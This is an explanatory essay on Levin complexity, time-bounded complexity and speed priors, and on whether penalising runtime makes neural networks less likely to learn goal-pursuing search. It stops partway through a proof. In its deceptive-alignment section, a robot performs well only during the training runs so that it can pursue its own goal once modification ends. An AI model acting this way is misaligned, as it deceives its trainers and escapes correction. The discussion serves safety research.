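# Levin Complexity, Speed Priors and the Goals That Neural Networks Learn

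## Programs, runtime and the two kinds of solution a network can learn

A neural network is a computation with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training changes until the network does well on a set of examples. Many settings of the weights do equally well on these examples, but they can differ in how they arrive at their answers and in what they do on inputs unlike the training data. AI safety researchers have asked whether training tends to produce networks that represent a goal and search for ways to reach it, since that goal may be one the developers never chose.

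A well-known argument for expecting networks to pursue goals starts from the premise that training favours simple solutions. A goal together with a search procedure is a simple way to produce a lot of competent behaviour, so training should favour that too. In most versions of the argument, "simple" means short to write down. Search procedures are often short to write down but slow to run, so a measure of simplicity that counts running time as well as length, such as Levin complexity or a speed prior, could lead to the opposite conclusion.

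### A trained network as a program

After training, a neural network is a program in the sense that its weights are fixed and it turns inputs into outputs by a definite procedure. Like any program, it has a length and a runtime, which is the number of steps it takes. Runtime can vary with the input. For example, a path-finding program takes longer on a large maze than on a small one. A runtime figure therefore means little unless we know whether it is for a single input, the worst case, the average, or the total over many inputs.

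Most current language models are transformers. They read and write text in tokens, which are often words or parts of words. The input passes through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step moves information between positions in the text, and then a small network called a multi-layer perceptron processes each position separately. One run from input to output is called a forward pass. It produces one token, which the model adds to its input before running again. The number of layers is the same whether the token is easy or hard, so a single forward pass can't keep running until it solves a problem, the way a maze-solving program on an ordinary computer can run until it finds the exit.

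### Description length

The description length of an object, usually called its Kolmogorov complexity and written K, is the number of bits in the shortest program in a fixed language that produces it. Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin arrived at the idea independently in the mid-1960s while working on induction, information and randomness respectively (Bédard, 2025, *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*).

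*Algorithmic Information Theory* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) gives the example of a string of 10,000 ones. A one-line loop prints it, and the only part of the loop that depends on the string's length is the number 10,000, which takes about 14 bits. The digits of pi look random but also have a short program. The results of 10,000 coin tosses almost never do, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. Fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than the string itself. The definition also applies to behaviour, which is what matters for networks. The complexity of a behaviour is the number of bits in the shortest program that gives the right output for every input.

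The length of the shortest program for a job depends on the programming language, but only up to a constant. This result is called the invariance theorem. Suppose the shortest Java program for some job has 1,000 bits. Putting a Java translator written in LISP in front of it gives a LISP program for the same job, so the shortest LISP program has at most 1,000 bits plus the length of the translator. The translator is the same for every job, and the argument also works in the other direction, so the two lengths differ by at most a constant C that doesn't depend on the job.

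How useful this bound is depends on the size of C. Kolmogorov, quoted in *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008), expected reasonable languages to differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. Changing the language can shift the length of each solution by up to C, so the gap between two solutions can shift by up to 2C. If C is a few hundred bits, an advantage of a million bits survives any reasonable change of language, but an advantage of fifty bits may not. Sterkenburg (2026) adds in *Solomonoff Induction* that, for a given sequence, someone who is free to choose the two languages afterwards can make the difference as large as they like. For this reason, Carlsmith (2023) doubts in *Scheming AIs* that one can ignore the constant when comparing the goals a network might learn. Carlsmith often prefers to ask how many of its own parameters the network uses to encode an algorithm,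 which requires no outside language.

Before any data arrive, the Solomonoff prior gives an output x the weight m(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), summed over all programs p that output x. Here |p| is the length of p in bits, so each extra bit halves a program's contribution. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) restates Levin's theorem that m(x) equals 2^(−K(x)) to within a constant factor, where K(x) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x. Neither formula takes into account how long a program runs.

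### Inductive bias

Inductive bias is what makes training pick one solution over another that fits the training data equally well. Every learning method has some, because its assumptions must help it in some circumstances and hurt it in others, as Sterkenburg explains. There is evidence for a version of the claim that training has an inductive bias towards simple solutions.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, studied networks that learn Boolean functions, which map strings of bits to a yes or a no. They gave the networks random weights and looked at which functions resulted. A function's probability fell roughly as 2 to the power of minus its estimated description length. They used a standard data-compression method for the estimate because no program can compute K itself in general. These networks were therefore biased towards compressible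 functions before any training. Sterkenburg grants that the finding is interesting but resists reading it as a preference for short programs in some universal sense, because any predictor favours outputs that are short under some compressor. The experiment identifies a bias that matches one type of compressor, but does not establish where that bias serves the network well.

Developers commonly train with weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) proves a theorem that links small weights to short programs among networks that compute the same function. For transformers that apply the same layer repeatedly and store each weight at a fixed precision, the smallest overall weight size that suffices to compute a function f grows in proportion to K(f)/log₂ K(f). The logarithm comes from the positions of the weights. In a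 network with n non-zero weights, locating each one takes about log₂ n bits, so the whole network can hold about n log₂ n bits of program.

The theorem concerns the best possible weights and doesn't establish whether training finds them. It also assumes that the network can loop for as long as the computation requires, and Musat leaves time limits to future work. This assumption matters a good deal here because a single forward pass has a time limit.

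### Searching for an answer and storing one

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) gave the argument from simplicity to goals its standard form in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. A goal-pursuing solution, which they call a mesa-optimizer, is a learned program that represents an objective and searches for actions that score well on it. A heuristic solution is a learned program that maps situations to actions using stored rules or answers, without searching. The two differ in their inner workings, so good results alone do not reveal which one a network has learned. A bottle cap, for example, keeps water in a bottle very reliably, although only its designer did any searching.

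Some tasks need little search. A few rules suffice for perfect tic-tac-toe, whereas the best chess algorithms that Hubinger and colleagues could point to combined learned heuristics with an explicit search through possible moves. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (Vendrov, 2022) treats search as a matter of degree, so a program is more search-like the more candidates it evaluates before returning the best one.

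A program that searches for an answer can be shorter than one that stores it. Suppose that training uses only one long, complicated maze, and that the network must output a path from start to finish. The network could store the list of turns, which gets longer with every junction on the path. It could instead contain a general procedure for finding a way through any maze. That procedure reads the layout from its input, so it stays the same length however large the maze is. Hubinger and colleagues observe that if training selects for short programs, it may arrive at a solver for all mazes even though it only ever presented one.

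They have a second argument, which turns on variety. Suppose a task comes in N variants, each of which needs a completely different policy, and suppose training has P bits of optimization to spend, where one bit is enough to halve the set of candidate policies. Training can spend f(x) bits on building a network that does x bits of search of its own on whichever variant it meets. The remaining P − f(x) bits have to cover all N variants. Each variant then gets

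(P − f(x))/N + x

bits in total. If f is smooth and its slope rises with x, the best choice is the point where f′(x) = N: more search is worth building in until one further bit of it costs N bits of training. Varied tasks therefore favour search. Hubinger and colleagues present this as a toy model with questionable assumptions. They also note that x has a ceiling, because a trained network has only so much computing power available when it runs. That is a limit on runtime, and where it is low the variety of the task cannot buy much search.

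### The 2019 hypothesis

Hubinger and colleagues hypothesised that a penalty on description length favours goal-pursuing solutions and a penalty on runtime disfavours them. They reasoned that a network that searches does work at runtime that could have been done during training, so if every runtime step is penalised, it is better to work out useful heuristics during training and store them in the network.

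The 2019 argument was a theoretical conjecture without experimental evidence. It gives the direction of each pressure, and in the maze the two pressures conflict. The list of turns is long, but following it takes one step per turn. The solver is short but may have to explore a great many dead ends. Either can score better on a measure that counts both length and runtime, depending on how many extra steps count as much as one extra bit, and the argument doesn't specify that number.

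A runtime penalty is not clearly good for safety either. The same paper calls it "a double-edged sword", because a goal-pursuing network that arises despite the penalty will be under pressure to have a goal that takes little computation to pursue. Evolution illustrates this. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that a stubbed toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later. Disliking pain, which is a proxy for what evolution selected for, saves the child that computation. A network short of time might likewise acquire a convenient proxy for its training objective, and the two could diverge in new situations.

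### Deceptive alignment

Training can sometimes correct a wrong goal, because a network that pursues one will often score badly. But it may fail to correct a model that performs well in training as a means to a goal of its own, which is called a deceptively aligned model.

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a robot on a three-by-three grid. Training rewards it for reaching corner A, but its own goal is to reach corner B as often as possible. It will run five times, and training can alter it only after each of the first two runs. If it goes to B on the first run, training changes its goal to A and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A on the first two runs and to B on the rest, it reaches B three times. The robot will choose the second plan only if its goal extends past the next change to its weights, it has some model of what training selects for, and it expects the threat of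 modification to end.

A deceptively aligned model can have a very simple goal, which shortens its description. But it has to reason from that goal to the behaviour that training rewards, which adds to its runtime. Penalising length may therefore favour deception while penalising runtime discourages it, much as with search.

### A millisecond and the end of the universe

Vendrov points out that description length is an odd guide to real networks, because it doesn't distinguish between a program that finishes in a millisecond and one that is still running at the heat death of the universe. Bogosort, which Vendrov suggests is probably the shortest sorting procedure, shuffles a list at random until it is in order. For twenty different items, that takes about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ shuffles on average, or about 77 years at a billion shuffles a second. Merge sort, a standard method with a slightly longer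 program, needs fewer than a hundred comparisons for the same list.

Human programmers often look for something close to the shortest program that solves a problem exactly, because their time costs more than the computer's. Vendrov argues that gradient descent, the usual training method, instead adjusts the parameters of a fixed-size computation, with perhaps fifty sequential steps and a fixed amount of memory, to find the best approximate answer within those limits. Any capacity the network uses for search is unavailable for a better stored policy. Vendrov allows an exception for tasks with few regularities to exploit, such as randomised mazes, where there may be no good heuristics to store and search takes relatively few resources.

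The essay contains no measurements, and its conclusion that gradient descent does not select for search remains open to dispute. The objection to pure description length is harder to dispute. A network cannot learn a program that cannot finish running inside it, however short the program is, so a measure meant to predict what training finds must account for runtime. Levin complexity does this by adding the base-2 logarithm of the program's runtime to its length.

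## How Levin complexity and time-bounded complexity charge for time

A measure of simplicity can account for runtime with a limit or a penalty. A limit excludes every program that runs for more than a set number of steps and adds no penalty below that number. A penalty grows with every step a program takes, or with every doubling of its steps. Levin complexity uses a mild penalty. Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much time and memory computations need, also has a measure that uses a limit and one that uses a much steeper penalty. All three measure strings of bits, so the programs take no input, and each prints one string x and stops.

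### Three measures

Time-bounded complexity is description length with a cap of t steps:

K^t(x) = min { |p| : p prints x within t steps }

Lowering the time limit t can exclude programs but cannot add any, so K^t(x) is at least K(x) and never decreases as t gets smaller.

Somebody has to choose t before K^t means anything. Levin complexity does not require a time limit fixed in advance, which *On the existence of strong proof complexity generators* (2022) names as its advantage. Its definition is

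Kt(x) = min over p of ( |p| + log t(p,x) )

where t(p,x) is the number of steps p takes to print x and the logarithm is to base 2. (The notation is unfortunate: K^t with a raised t is the cap, Kt on one line is the price.) The computer scientist Leonid Levin developed the idea in the early 1970s but, as Allender recounts, published a formal definition only in 1984. Leonard Adleman had described something very similar in a 1979 technical report under the name "potential".

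*Power from Random Strings* (Allender, Buhrman and colleagues, 2006) also studies a measure called KT, in which every step counts as much as a bit. A fixed machine receives a description d, any bit of which it can look up directly, and a position i. It must return the i-th bit of x within t steps, rather than print the whole string. KT(x) is the smallest value of |d| + t for which this works at every position. Counting each step as a full bit is workable because KT measures only the time needed to return a single bit. Printing a million ones takes at least a million steps, so counting every step of the whole run would make that very regular string look as complex as a random one. Returning any single bit of it takes only a few dozen steps, enough to check that i is no greater than a million.

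The three measures can rank the same two programs differently. Suppose only two programs matter for a 2,000-bit string. Program A stores the string and prints it in 2,000 steps. Program B is 100 bits long but takes 2^40 steps, about a trillion, and must run its whole computation to produce even one bit.

- Under K^t the answer depends on the cap. With a limit of a million steps only A qualifies, so K^t(x) is 2,000. With a limit of two trillion, B qualifies too and K^t(x) drops to 100.
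- Under Kt, A costs 2,000 + 11 = 2,011 bits and B costs 100 + 40 = 140, so B wins easily.
- Under KT, A costs 2,000 bits plus a dozen or so steps to look up a position. B costs more than a trillion.

Levin complexity penalizes long running times only lightly because each doubling of the running time adds just one bit. Going from 1,000 steps to 2,000 adds as much as going from a billion to two billion.

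Kt and K^t are closely related, since

Kt(x) = min over t of ( K^t(x) + log t ).

Let t be the runtime of the program that achieves Kt(x). That program finishes within a cap of t, so K^t(x) is at most its length, and K^t(x) + log t is at most Kt(x). In the other direction, for any t, the program that achieves K^t(x) finishes in t steps or fewer, so Kt(x) is at most K^t(x) + log t. Kt(x) is therefore the minimum of K^t(x) + log t over all caps t. In the example, K^t(x) takes two values as t grows, first 2,000 and then 100. For each value, the sum is lowest at the smallest t where that value applies, so Kt(x) is the smaller of 2,011 and 140.

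### Where the logarithm comes from

The logarithm, which softens the penalty for running time, comes from a search method that Levin devised for problems whose answers are easy to check but hard to find.

Suppose some program would print the answer, but nobody knows which program or how long it needs. Running candidates one after another fails if one of them loops forever. Levin's method instead runs them in phases and gives shorter programs more time. In phase i, every program p of at most i bits runs from the beginning for 2^(i−|p|) steps. The next phase doubles each program's step limit and adds programs one bit longer.

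A program that needs t steps finishes in phase i if t is at most 2^(i−|p|). Taking logarithms, this is the condition

|p| + log t ≤ i

so the phase in which a program first finishes is its length plus the logarithm of its runtime, rounded up. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, give this derivation. The search therefore reaches x in the phase given by Kt(x).

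A toy machine with only three programs makes this concrete. Program A is the single bit 0 and never stops. Program B is 10 and prints x after 20 steps. Program C is 110 and prints x after 5 steps. Each phase gives them these allowances:

| Phase | A (1 bit, never stops) | B (2 bits, needs 20 steps) | C (3 bits, needs 5 steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | – | – |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | – |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
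| 4 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 16 | 8 | 4 |
| 6 | 32 | 16 | 8: finishes |
| 7 | 64 | 32: would finish | – |

C finishes in phase 6, since 3 + log 5 is about 5.3. B would have finished in phase 7, since 2 + log 20 is about 6.3. B is the shortest program for x, so K(x) is 2, but C gives x its Levin complexity. By the time C prints x, the search has run A for 63 steps, B for 31 and C for 12, a total of 106. A, the endless loop, took more than half of these steps but did not stop the search from reaching C.

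The way the search divides its time limits the total number of steps. In the usual set-up, no program is the beginning of another, so the fractions 2^(−|p|) add up to at most 1 over all programs. Phase i therefore takes at most 2^i steps, and all phases up to i take fewer than 2^(i+1). If a program of length |p| solves the problem in t steps, the whole search takes fewer than 4 × 2^|p| × t steps, not counting the time spent checking answers and switching between programs. For a 20-bit program, the search can take up to about four million times as many steps as the program itself. This factor is enormous, but it doesn't depend on how long the program runs, and the searcher doesn't need to know the program in advance.

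One bit of program length is worth one doubling of runtime because each extra bit halves a program's share of the time. Dividing the time differently would change this trade-off between length and time, and the speed priors of Schmidhuber and of Filan and colleagues differ in this respect. *The New AI* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a later search method with a similar rule, in which no program gets more runtime than its probability times the total search time. That method learned a general solver for the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which n disks take at least 2^n − 1 moves. The solver stays the same as disks are added, even though each new disk roughly doubles the number of moves.

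### Storing an answer and searching for it blindly

A program that has to open a lock with a 40-bit combination could store the combination, which adds 40 bits to its length. Or it could try all 2^40 combinations in turn, which takes only short instructions but much more time. Levin complexity adds the base-2 logarithm of the running time to the program's length, so the search also adds about 40 bits to the total.

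This holds for answers of any length. A program that stores an n-bit answer scores n for its length, plus about log n for the time to print the answer. Blind search scores n + log c + s, where c is the number of steps to test one candidate and s is the number of bits in the loop and the test. If the test comes with the problem, as when the lock is there to try, s is small, and Levin complexity gives almost no reason to prefer either program.

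A search that exploits structure in the problem does better. Suppose the lock clicks when its first 20 bits are right. The program can find these in at most 2^20 tries and the remaining 20 in another 2^20, which makes 2^21 tries and a charge of 21 bits. If the lock clicks after every correct bit, 80 tries are enough and the charge is about 6 bits. Each halving of the search time relative to blind search saves one bit over storage. A goal-pursuing solution therefore gains under Kt only if its search is faster than blind search.

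A cap of ten million steps rules out blind search for 40 bits, but it allows both searches on the clicking locks and adds nothing for their time. If each step instead adds one bit, storing the combination gives a lower total than searching for it, even for the lock that clicks at every bit, because storage adds 40 bits and the search adds at least 80.

### Changing the machine

Changing the programming language shifts description length by at most a constant. Runtime is less stable, because a machine that simulates another may slow it down by more than a constant factor. Filan and colleagues assume that one universal machine can simulate another with only polynomial overhead. Then a program that takes t steps on the old machine takes at most a × t^k steps on the new one, for some fixed a and k, and the time term in its Levin complexity rises from log t to at most k log t + log a.

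If k is 1, the change only adds a constant to Kt. A machine ten times slower adds 3.3 bits to every program's Kt, so their ranking stays the same. Under KT, the same slowdown multiplies the time term by ten. If k is 2, the time term in Kt can double, so 2^60 steps can add 120 bits instead of 60. Schmidhuber recommends machines with several work tapes because single-tape machines can suffer this quadratic slowdown. The worst case arises when a program uses a lot of memory and the machine must keep moving along its tape. Blind search for a short answer needs little memory and would slow down much less.

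A program that is thousands of bits shorter than another but a billion times slower scores better under Kt on any reasonable machine. Storage and blind search tie under Kt only up to the machine's overhead. A fixed time limit is more sensitive to the choice of machine, since a program that just meets a limit of t steps on one machine may exceed it on another.

### Can anyone compute it?

No program can compute K for every string. If we have found a 500-bit program for x, a 300-bit program that is still running might also print x, and there is no general way to tell whether it will ever stop. For Kt, we can limit how long we run each program. Every n-bit string has a program that stores it, so its Kt is at most about n + log n plus a constant. A program p that has run for more than 2^(n + log n + constant − |p|) steps can't give a lower value, even if it later prints x. We can therefore compute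 Kt(x) in a finite time by running every program up to its limit.

However, this method takes exponential time, more than 2^1000 steps for a string of 1,000 bits, and nobody knows whether a fundamentally faster one exists. Complexity theorists study the yes-or-no problem of deciding, given x and a number s, whether Kt(x) is at most s. The survey *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, October 2026) still lists it as an open problem to prove that no deterministic algorithm can decide this in time polynomial in the length of the input.

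There is good evidence that no fast algorithm computes Kt. Allender and colleagues showed that the strings whose Kt is at least half their length form a complete set for exponential time, which means that any problem solvable in exponential time can be translated into questions about which strings are in the set. Some of these problems provably have no fast algorithm. But the translations may use random choices or a fixed hint for each input size, and Allender and colleagues also proved that the usual, simpler kind of translation doesn't work. A fast algorithm for Kt would therefore give every exponential-time problem a fast solution that uses hints, and nobody has been able to rule out such solutions.

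In a randomised version of Kt, the program may toss coins and must print x with probability at least two thirds. Oliveira proved in 2019 that no fast randomised algorithm can compute this measure, and Goldberg and colleagues explain the proof. Such an algorithm could tell strings with structure from random ones, and a known construction would turn this ability into a fast learner for any function that a small circuit of logic gates computes. A separate theorem shows that if such a learner exists, then some problem solvable in randomised exponential time has no small circuits. But small circuits can translate every problem solvable in randomised exponential time into questions about randomised Kt, so the algorithm would give that problem small circuits, which is a contradiction. The same reasoning would work for ordinary Kt if a fast algorithm for it led to a learner that used no randomness,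 but that step is missing.

When t is moderate, computing K^t belongs to NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, because one can check a proposed short program by running it for t steps. Goldberg and colleagues report that the problem has no fast algorithm if standard secure cryptography exists. *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity* (2022) cites a proof by Hirahara that does not need this assumption, but it applies only to time limits that grow faster than any polynomial in the length of the string.

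Training a network doesn't involve computing any of these quantities, so training could favour solutions with low Kt even though the quantities are hard to compute. But because of this difficulty, researchers cannot test the idea by calculating the Kt of a real network's behaviour. They have to reason about particular programs or use stand-ins such as data compressors.

### Short descriptions that all take long to run

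Some strings have short programs, but only slow ones. The physicist Charles Bennett called such strings logically deep. In one version of the definition, the depth of a string x is the runtime of the fastest program for x whose length is within some fixed number of bits of the shortest. A string of a million ones is shallow because a short program prints it quickly. A record of a million coin tosses is also shallow, because its shortest program more or less stores the string, and printing a stored string is fast. A list of the result of every chess position under perfect play is probably deep. A short program could produce it by applying the rules of chess and analyzing every position exhaustively, but that would take far too long to run in practice, and no fast short program is known.

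Depth in this sense describes how a string is produced. Goldberg and colleagues use a related quantity, computational depth, which is roughly the number of bits that a time limit adds to a string's description. They cite a law that fast computations, even with access to random numbers, are very unlikely to increase computational depth by more than a logarithmic amount, so deep strings almost never arise quickly from shallow ones.

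A deep string can still have a low Levin complexity. Suppose a million-bit string has a 1,000-bit program that takes 2^60 steps, and every other program much shorter than the string is as slow. At a billion steps a second, the 1,000-bit program runs for about 37 years. Its score under Kt is 1,060 bits, compared with slightly more than a million for a program that stores the whole string and prints it.

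This limits how far Kt resolves Vendrov's objection to pure description length. Kt does penalize runtime, but 2^100 steps, which would take about 40 trillion years at the same speed, add only 100 bits. Kt does almost as badly on Vendrov's sorting example. For twenty items, counting each shuffle or comparison as one step, merge sort's runtime adds about 54 fewer bits than bogosort's. If merge sort's program is longer by more than that, which is about seven characters of ordinary text, bogosort has the lower Kt.

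### From strings to functions

A trained network computes a function, so it has to respond to many inputs. A program's runtime, unlike its length, may differ between inputs, but Levin's formula includes only one runtime.

One option is to measure complexity on a single input. Goldberg and colleagues define Kt(x | y) as the Levin complexity of x when the program can read y without y counting toward its length. Here y can be the input and x the right response. This works for one input at a time, but the program that minimizes Kt may ignore y and print a stored response that would be wrong for any other input. Measuring a whole function requires fixing a single program that handles every input and deciding how to combine its runtimes.

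Suppose a program takes 2^10 steps on 99% of inputs and 2^40 steps on the remaining 1%, and has to deal with 2^20 inputs, about a million. Its charge for time could be any of the following:

| Runtime used in the charge | Bits |
|---|---|
| One easy input | 10 |
| Average of the logarithms | 10.3 |
| Logarithm of the average | 33.4 |
| Worst case | 40 |
| Logarithm of the total | 53.4 |
| Sum of the logarithms over all inputs | about 10.8 million |

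The logarithm of the average is far above the average of the logarithms because a few very slow inputs dominate an average runtime, and taking the logarithm first reduces their influence. Averages also depend on which inputs are common, so a program that is fast on the training data may be slow on other data. The worst case avoids this problem, but only if input size is limited, since many programs take longer and longer as their inputs grow. When two programs run on the same inputs, the total runtime ranks them in the same way as the average, because its logarithm is always that of the average plus a constant, which is 20 bits here.

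Kt and KT each have one of these choices built in when the string to be described is a truth table, a list of a function's outputs for all possible inputs. A program that prints the table must work through every input, so Kt adds the logarithm of the total runtime to the program's length. For a function of n bits with a yes-or-no output, the table has 2^n entries, so printing it adds at least n bits. For KT, the program computes one entry at a time and must produce each within t steps. KT therefore adds the worst-case runtime on a single input, at one bit per step, which brings it close to circuit size.

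Whether storage or search scores lower can depend on how the runtimes are added up. Suppose there are 2^20 locks, each with its own random 40-bit combination. Storing all the combinations takes 40 × 2^20 bits, or about 42 million. A program that finds any lock's combination by blind search might be 500 bits long. It scores 540 bits if we add the logarithm of its worst-case runtime, and 560 if we add the logarithm of its total runtime across all the locks. Storage and search tied for a single lock, but search now wins by about 42 million bits, because the program's length is counted once and repeating the search about a million times adds only 20 bits to the logarithm. If we instead add 40 bits for each lock, search also scores about 42 million bits, and the two tie again.

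## The speed prior and how much it favours fast programs

Levin complexity gives a string a single score based on its best program. To predict how a sequence will continue, we need a probability for each possible continuation. A speed prior is a probability distribution that gives low weight to strings that take long to compute. Schmidhuber proposed the original, S_Fast, in *The Speed Prior* (2002), and Filan and colleagues later proposed a variant, S_Kt. Despite its name, S_Fast often gives more weight to a short, slow program than to a longer, fast one, and does so more often than S_Kt.

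### Why Schmidhuber wanted a new prior

The Solomonoff prior weights a string x by adding up 2^(−|p|) over programs p. For prediction, the sum usually includes every program whose output begins with x. Predicting the next bit then means comparing the weight of x followed by 0 with that of x followed by 1. These weights are uncomputable in general, for the same reason that K is.

Schmidhuber also objected that the Solomonoff prior gives high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute, which doesn't fit our intuitive idea of simplicity. If a 10-bit program prints x after 2^100 steps, x gets a weight of at least 1/1024, just as it would if the program took 50 steps.

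Computable alternatives already existed, but they required choices that Schmidhuber considered ad hoc. Minimum description length methods, for example, look for the shortest encoding of the data within a class of models that the user has to pick. Schmidhuber instead reasoned that if a machine generates the data deterministically, its computing resources are probably limited, so data that take a lot of computation should be rare. He postulated that the total probability of all strings that no method can compute within t steps is at most inversely proportional to t.

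Schmidhuber applied the speed prior to the whole universe. In Serious Science, he argues that no physical evidence contradicts the idea that a finite program computes the universe's entire history, and he assumes that the speed prior governs which program it is. On this view, nothing in nature is truly random. He predicted that even when a neutron decays would turn out to follow from a short and fast algorithm.

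### Building S_Fast from phases

S_Fast takes its name from an algorithm called FAST, which goes through the phases of Levin's search without a problem to solve and writes down whatever the programs print. Each phase takes roughly twice as long as the one before, so Schmidhuber gives each phase half the weight of the one before:

S_Fast(x) = Σ over phases i of 2^(−i) × ( Σ 2^(−|p|) over programs p that print x in phase i )

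On the toy machine from the previous section, program C has 3 bits, needs 5 steps, and first finishes in phase 6. It also finishes in every later phase, so it contributes 2^(−3) × (2^(−6) + 2^(−7) + …) = 2^(−8). Program B has 2 bits, needs 20 steps, and first finishes in phase 7. It contributes 2^(−2) × (2^(−7) + 2^(−8) + …), which is also 2^(−8). Levin complexity ranks C ahead of B, but S_Fast gives them equal weight.

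The reason is that S_Fast charges for length twice. A program first finishes in the phase given by |p| + log t, rounded up, so the weight of that phase is about 2^(−|p|)/t. This already includes one charge for length, since long programs get less time per phase and finish later. The inner sum then multiplies by 2^(−|p|) again. Filan and colleagues prove in their Proposition 3 that, up to a constant factor,

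S_Fast(x) = Σ 2^(−2|p|) / t(p,x)

where the sum is over all programs that print x. The constant is small, because each program's exact contribution is between one and two times its term in this sum.

Schmidhuber also describes S_Fast as the output of a program whose bits are chosen by coin tosses, which makes both penalties visible. The procedure, called GUESS, starts with a time allowance of one step. Whenever the allowance runs out, it tosses a coin and either doubles the allowance or stops. Whenever the program needs another bit, a coin toss supplies it, and the allowance halves. To produce a particular program p, all |p| of its bits must come up right, which has probability 2^(−|p|). The allowance must also double enough times to cover t steps and offset |p| halvings, which has a probability of about 2^(−|p|)/t.

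### S_Kt and a pair of programs that changes places

Filan and colleagues define their variant directly from Levin complexity:

S_Kt(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|) / t(p,x)

S_Kt gives each program a weight of 2 to the power of minus its score under Kt. In terms of phases, this weight is 2^(−i), without the extra factor of 2^(−|p|), again up to a constant factor.

Suppose program A has 10 bits and runs for 2^20 steps, about a million, while program B has 20 bits and runs for 2^5 steps, or 32. If both print the same string, they contribute the following weights:

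| Prior | A: 10 bits, 2^20 steps | B: 20 bits, 2^5 steps | Prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solomonoff | 2^−10 | 2^−20 | A |
| S_Fast (approximately) | 2^−40 | 2^−45 | A |
| S_Kt | 2^−30 | 2^−25 | B |

Program B is ten bits longer than program A and 2^15 times as fast. Under S_Kt, an extra bit must cut the runtime by more than half to increase a program's weight, so B outweighs A because it is more than 2^10 times as fast. Under S_Fast, an extra bit must cut the runtime to less than a quarter, so B would have to be more than 2^20 times as fast. S_Fast therefore gives A more weight, as the Solomonoff prior does, even though A takes over 30,000 times as long.

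### How strongly the priors favour speed

Both priors satisfy Schmidhuber's postulate. For S_Kt, the strings that no program can print within t steps have a total weight of at most 1/t. (If one such string is the beginning of another, only the shorter one counts, since its weight already includes the other's.) This is because every program p that prints such a string runs for more than t steps, so p has a weight of less than 2^(−|p|)/t, and the values of 2^(−|p|) add up to at most 1. All the strings that take more than a million steps therefore share at most a millionth of the total weight, whereas the Solomonoff prior has no such limit.

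Filan and colleagues also prove that, as a sequence gets longer, the fastest programs for it come to hold almost all the weight under S_Kt, as Schmidhuber had shown for S_Fast. Suppose that some program p prints the first n symbols within f(n) steps, and let g(n) be any function that grows faster than f(n). Programs that need at least g(n) steps together weigh at most 1/g(n), while p alone weighs at least 2^(−|p|)/f(n), so the slower programs' share of the weight shrinks to zero as n grows. Filan and colleagues knew of no distributions other than S_Fast and S_Kt with both properties.

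This preference for speed may show only on very long sequences. Suppose one program prints n symbols in n steps, and another is 20 bits shorter but takes n² steps. Under S_Kt, the slow program has more weight until the sequence is 2^20 symbols long, about a million. Under S_Fast, the switch comes at 2^40, about a trillion. If the slow program is 900 bits shorter, which is only about 110 characters of ordinary text, then even under S_Kt it has more weight until the sequence has 2^900 symbols, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A program that is slower by a constant factor, however large, always keeps some share of the weight.

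### How well the priors predict

A predictor based on one of these priors guesses whichever next bit has more weight. If a short, fast program generates the sequence, the predictor makes few mistakes. Each time it guesses wrong, at least half the weight was on the wrong bit, so the weight of the true sequence falls by at least half. But that weight can never fall below the contribution of the program that generates the sequence. If this program is 100 bits long and prints n symbols in n² steps, its score under S_Kt after a million symbols is 100 + 40 = 140 bits, so the predictor can make at most about 140 mistakes in a million guesses. Under S_Fast, the limit is 200 + 40 = 240.

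For both priors, the number of mistakes grows only logarithmically with the sequence's length if some program prints the sequence in polynomial time. S_Fast penalizes a program's length twice, but this does little harm here because the program doesn't get longer as the sequence goes on.

Random data are harder. Filan and colleagues consider sequences that come from a probability distribution which a polynomial-time program can estimate to within a constant factor. Nobody can predict such a sequence perfectly, so they compare S_Kt with an ideal predictor that knows the distribution. If the ideal predictor expects to make L mistakes in n guesses, S_Kt's predictor expects to make at most

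2D + 2√(L × D)

more, where D grows only in proportion to log n. If L is 500 and D is 20, for example, that is at most 240 extra mistakes. The constants inside D depend on the distribution, so the theorem doesn't give one number that holds for every source of data.

Filan and colleagues could not prove a similar bound for S_Fast. Take a sequence of n coin tosses, which has a true probability of 2^(−n). A program that prints the sequence typically has to store it, which takes about n bits. S_Kt gives such a program a weight of 2^(−n) divided by its runtime, which is close to the true probability. S_Fast penalises each stored bit twice, so it gives the program a weight of about 2^(−2n). The proof method then bounds S_Fast's extra mistakes only by a number proportional to n, which is no guarantee. They suspect that S_Fast has no such guarantee, but they leave the question open. The missing bound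 matters less if, as Schmidhuber assumes, all data come from a deterministic computation.

### How long it takes to compute them

Unlike the Solomonoff prior, both speed priors can be computed to any relative accuracy. Filan and colleagues show that exponential time is enough for S_Fast, while their method for S_Kt takes doubly exponential time, roughly 2^(2^n) for a string of n bits. If a polynomial-time program prints the sequence, the time falls to polynomial for S_Fast and exponential for S_Kt.

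S_Fast is easier to compute than S_Kt because it penalises length twice. The method runs FAST for k phases and adds up the weights it has found. For S_Fast, all later phases together can add at most 2^(−k), so ten phases leave less than a thousandth of the total weight unaccounted for. For S_Kt, programs longer than k bits can add much more. There may be 2^(k+1) programs of k + 1 bits, each of which could finish in as little as k + 1 steps, the time it takes to read the program, and together they could weigh as much as 1/(k + 1). Reducing the remainder to a thousandth therefore takes about a thousand phases, and each phase takes more than twice as long as the last. These are only upper limits on the time needed, and a faster method might exist.

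No method can compute either prior in polynomial time, however, even approximately. The proof uses a sequence designed to defeat the prior:

1. Suppose a fast program could compute a good approximation of the prior.
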